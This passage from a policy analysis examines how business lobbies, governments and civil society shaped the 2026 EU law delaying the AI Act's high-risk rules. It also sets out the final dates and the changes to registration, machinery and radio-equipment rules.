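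CCIA's text resembles the Commission's proposal quite closely. Both link the start of the rules to the arrival of support for companies, both count guidance as support, and both use a 12-month period, though the Commission used it only for Annex I systems. BDI had also asked for such a link in July, but BusinessEurope had not, so the mechanism's design probably did not come from BusinessEurope's paper.

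Still, similarity between two texts is limited evidence of influence. If late standards are the problem, tying the rules to the standards is an obvious solution, and officials could have thought of it themselves. The analysis also leaves out some of what the technology lobbies failed to get. Armangau reports that CCIA complained on 19 November that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold at which a GPAI model counts as a systemic risk. The Commission also set latest dates by which the high-risk rules would have to apply, which CCIA and DigitalEurope had not included in the requests quoted in the analysis.

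BusinessEurope's absence from the analysis does not show that it had no influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were looking for the influence of large technology companies. Their evidence on the delay came from replies to the call for evidence, and BusinessEurope may not have replied. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists eight companies and associations that the Centre invited to respond to the allegations, and BusinessEurope is not among them.

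Meetings would be better evidence, but the Commission gives few details about them. Its proposal mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 without naming the participants. The meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl count are mostly between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament. Those meetings might affect the votes on the law, but they are not evidence of how the Commission drafted it.

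The monitoring template is the best evidence of BusinessEurope's own influence, because the request was narrow and the Commission granted it almost in full. But several other businesses asked for the same flexibility in the call for evidence, and companies raised it again at a Commission round table in September. BusinessEurope may have helped bring the subject to the Commission's attention, but the Commission would probably have heard about it anyway.

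### Other explanations for the delay

The Commission justified its proposal by saying that the standards and national authorities were late, which was true. Companies had already told it that missing standards and guidance were their main obstacle, in the consultation that closed on 4 June, six weeks before BusinessEurope published its paper.

The late standards cannot fully explain the November proposal. The Commission already knew in July that they were late, and it refused a delay. It could have responded with guidance alone, as some small firms preferred. The missed August deadlines were probably only part of what made changing the law more attractive between July and November.

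National governments may well have prompted the Commission's proposal. Poland had raised the idea of a pause in June, before BusinessEurope's paper, and Denmark kept it on the Council's agenda in the autumn. Their support counted for more than a lobby's because the Council has to approve any amendment to the AI Act. Some governments also stood to benefit from more time because they had missed the August deadline for naming their authorities under the Act. But only a minority of the 27 governments were known to support a pause, so the Commission was not simply giving way to a united Council.

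Draghi's speech gave the idea of a pause a respected advocate from outside the lobbies, but it probably did not prompt the omnibus. The Commission had been planning a digital package since early in the year and opened its call for evidence on the day he spoke. He may have made it easier for the Commission to include a delay in that package.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put more weight on the Trump administration, which they say backed a year-long campaign by technology companies for a delay. American pressure was real, and American companies that sell high-risk systems would gain from a postponement. But the Commission kept the duties for GPAI models in force, and those affect the largest American developers most directly. This suggests that it did not write the AI part of the package mainly to satisfy the administration.

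## Civil society's objections and the law adopted in June 2026

### Who objected, and to what

Some groups opposed a delay before the Commission had proposed one. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), which has a network of 21 national civil liberties groups, replied to the Commission's call for evidence in October. Its reply, *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), said that calls to stop the clock "must be rejected out of hand" and gave Bitkom, a German digital industry association, as an example of a group that wanted a 24-month pause. It cited BusinessEurope's July paper only on the overlap between two assessments. The AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, and the GDPR requires an assessment of risks from processing personal data. Liberties argued that the two differ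 in form and scope, so doing one should not excuse an organisation from the other.

Niestadt reports that shortly before the Commission published its proposal in November, a wider coalition of civil society organisations and trade unions demanded a halt to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital rights laws. Meeting this demand would have ruled out even changing the AI Act's dates.

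The European consumer organisation BEUC said the proposal went far beyond "targeted modification". It objected to the delay, the weaker duty to train staff in AI, the wider use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, the lighter rules for medium-sized companies and the end of a registration duty.

Restoring a registration requirement became the critics' most specific demand. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can decide that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. In February 2026 civil society groups, led by the digital rights organisation Access Now, wrote to lawmakers again to ask them to restore it. Without registration, outsiders would have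 had almost no way of knowing that a company had exempted its own system.

### The arguments against a delay

The most common objection was that people would go unprotected for longer. Liberties warned that during the delay companies would put many systems on the market without the Act's safeguards, including the fundamental rights assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by European Digital Rights, Amnesty International and other groups, adds that organisations already use AI in workplaces, policing, migration and the justice system. Neither text estimates how many people the delay would affect. Other laws, such as the GDPR, still apply to these systems, but the AI Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight start later.

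Lawmakers replied in the preamble to the final law that the late standards and missing national authorities would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the rules. The missing authorities are the stronger reason. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, points out that companies can comply without standards, whereas the Act legally needs an enforcement structure in each country. Still, the original dates would have bound companies even where no authority was ready to check on them, and many would presumably have complied.

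Some of the lost protection may be permanent, because the final law still exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. Among those systems, only the ones meant for public authorities must comply in any case, by 2 August 2030.

Liberties also argued that a delay would "penalize providers committed to upholding fundamental rights". A company that had paid for testing and documentation by August 2026 would compete for another 16 months with companies that had not. This is plausible, but Liberties named no such company. The Commission's AI Pact survey is also evidence against the argument, since many of the companies preparing early expected higher costs without standards. Their preparation also keeps most of its value, because the requirements for most high-risk systems are largely unchanged.

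The objection that has held up best is that a delay opens the law to further cuts. AlgorithmWatch writes that powerful actors can now treat the implementation of a new law as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The Commission had described its amendments as technical, and lawmakers called theirs "targeted", but by June 2026 lawmakers had also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Neither change was needed to delay the law. More changes may follow. The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of EU digital laws in a "digital fitness check", which the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* says is planned for the first quarter of 2027.

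When lawmakers reopened the Act, they also made it stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch accepts that these harms are severe but says the bans should not distract from the wider rollback.

Critics and business also disagreed about why the standards were late. Liberties held industry mainly responsible, citing reports that companies had too much influence on the committees. Those reports are evidence of influence, but they don't establish that companies slowed the work down. BusinessEurope had blamed the legislative decisions left to the committees.

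Two sets of official advisers took positions between the two sides. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Niestadt reports that they supported the general aim of easing the Act's implementation but opposed ending registration and weakening the duty on staff training. The European Economic and Social Committee, where employers, unions and other groups advise EU lawmakers, supported tying the high-risk dates to the standards. But it called for a procedure to register a company's decision that its system was not high-risk, or to notify the authorities where necessary.

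### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

Under its proposal, the Commission could have started the high-risk rules before the latest dates once it decided that companies had enough support. In October, CCIA had wanted the rules to wait for guidance or standards, but CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), dated January, asked lawmakers to remove this trigger and keep only the latest dates. The paper called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and said six months' notice was too short.

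Other business groups disagreed. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to begin a year after the standards were in place, which could have delayed the rules much longer if the standards were late again. In July, BusinessEurope had asked for a pause of a set number of months with no link to standards, so fixed dates were closer to its original request.

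Several governments also preferred fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments that 21 governments sent to the Council presidency in February. Ireland considered fixed dates "essential to provide legal certainty". Denmark agreed, and wanted the Commission's guidance to be ready at least six months before the rules applied. Finland was more worried about timing, and opposed additions such as new bans because they could push adoption closer to August, when the original rules would begin to apply.

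Fixed dates gave every company the longest delay in the Commission's proposal, but they probably made little difference to the public compared with the trigger. If the Commission had waited for the standards expected in April 2027, the Annex III rules could have begun in October 2027 at the earliest, one or two months before the fixed date. For Annex I systems, the difference would have been three or four months. These gaps would have been larger only if the Commission had decided that guidelines alone were enough.

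### The March letter and the June votes

On 12 March 2026, nearly 50 business associations asked the Parliament and the Council to request a separate proposal from the Commission that would only postpone the deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) presented this as a faster route and cited the sustainability laws, for which Parliament had approved new dates within weeks. CCIA had suggested the same in January as a fallback if negotiations dragged on.

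BusinessEurope did not sign the letter, but its German, Finnish and Swedish member federations did, as did the digital arms of its Danish and Irish members. They may have been speaking for their own industries, and BusinessEurope's absence does not show that it disagreed.

Besides more time, the signatories wanted lawmakers to move products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and radio equipment, out of the AI Act's direct requirements. A separate law on the dates would have let them pursue this change without an August deadline. It would also have been consistent with the critics' fear that a delay was the first step towards weaker rules.

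The letter puts a small or medium-sized company's initial costs for a high-risk system at up to €319,000, citing the Commission's original impact assessment. Niestadt, citing the same assessment, gives a maximum of €10,000. The higher figure probably includes setting up a quality management system, which a company that already has one would not need to do.

The Commission did not put forward a separate proposal. On 13 March the Council agreed on a position with fixed dates, and five days later two parliamentary committees backed the same dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. The Parliament and the Council had therefore largely agreed on the length of the delay before they began negotiating.

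Product rules took longer to settle, and disputes over Annex I delayed an agreement expected in late April, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and on 13 May the Council promised in writing to approve it, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Parliament voted for the law on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

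### What the final law changed

The European Union's final text sets these dates:

| Rules | Original start | BusinessEurope's request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 or later | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 or later | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
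| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | No request | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for GPAI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Grace period for the code only | No change | No change |

BusinessEurope had asked for a delay of at least 24 months. It got 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

The law does more to address BusinessEurope's complaint that companies would have only six months between the Commission's guidelines and the Annex III rules. If the Commission adopts the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, as planned, companies will have about 11 months. For Annex I systems, the Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply, on how to combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law.

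Providers that decide their system is not high-risk still have to register it, but the law deletes two items from the entry: a short summary of the reasons for that decision and the countries where the system is available. The provider still has to state which legal exemption it relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment. AlgorithmWatch says the plan to delete the registration duty was one of the Commission's worst proposals. It also complains that, under the adopted law, researchers and affected people will have less information for checking companies' decisions. The missing summary is a real loss because the name of an exemption reveals little about whether it applies.

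Providers of generative AI must mark their output so that others can detect it is artificial. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give systems already on the market six more months to comply, while Parliament's committees wanted three and CCIA wanted twelve. The law gives those systems four more months, but gives no extra time to systems that come onto the market from 2 August 2026.

The law does not postpone the duties of GPAI model providers or create a grace period for the code of practice. The Commission loses its power to make the code generally valid in the EU, but must publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

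The final law moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while those in Section B follow their own sector's law, into which the Commission writes similar requirements. For machinery, the Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, applying by 2 August 2028. The business associations had wanted many more products moved. For products still in Section A, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements if product law already protects people at least as well.

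On radio equipment, BusinessEurope gained an exclusion that the Commission had not proposed. The law excludes products from the high-risk category if they need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Radio Equipment Directive requires outside assessments mainly because of such risks, so the exclusion could cover most of the products BusinessEurope was concerned about. The law does not adopt BusinessEurope's reading that a radio product made to harmonised standards is not high-risk.

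The law also meets two smaller requests at least in part. The template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale will be voluntary, and organisations can reuse parts of their data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. They still have to do both assessments, as Liberties wanted.

### Reactions after adoption

The machinery change drew the strongest criticism from trade unions. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both from ETUC, give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. They fear that the AI Act's safeguards for such systems will be only partly carried over into machinery law. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but they argue that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not replace one.

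The wait is no longer than for other Annex I products, whose rules also begin in August 2028. The uncertainty about what the rules will contain is a more serious problem. The law lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect, including those on risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. It omits the article that requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. AlgorithmWatch is also concerned about machines that set the pace of work or monitor staff. Software that allocates tasks or evaluates workers should still be high-risk under Annex III, but it may be hard to distinguish from a machine's ordinary controls.

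Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, criticised the law for nearly the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, she argues that the Act demands too much and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In her view, the main problems are in the Act's design. For example, the standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, and too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Companies that lacked a standard in 2026 might still not have it by the new deadline.

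That criticism would be strong if the standards were delayed again, but several are currently scheduled for April 2027, about eight months before the Annex III rules apply. If they arrive on time, the extra time will have solved much of the problem for companies that mainly needed a standard, but it won't help those that have difficulty with the requirements themselves.

Businesses also had complaints. In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive too slow and complicated. BusinessEurope's Martynas Barysas said the effort to cut burdens was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. He was referring to the whole drive, which covers energy, chemicals and farming as well as digital law, so we can infer little from his remark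 about the AI Act delay.

By then BusinessEurope had turned to the other half of the digital omnibus, the proposal on data and cybersecurity. Its open letter of 27 May 2026, *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity*, is almost entirely about data protection and does not mention the AI Act's deadlines. Beyrer complained that the Council's drafts were reducing the omnibus to "a symbolic change". He particularly wanted a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same information could count as personal for one company but not another, depending on whether the company could identify the people concerned.

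The Council of the EU agreed its position on that proposal on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition. As of December 2026, Parliament's work on the proposal is on hold because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by BusinessEurope's Swedish member, Svenskt Näringsliv.
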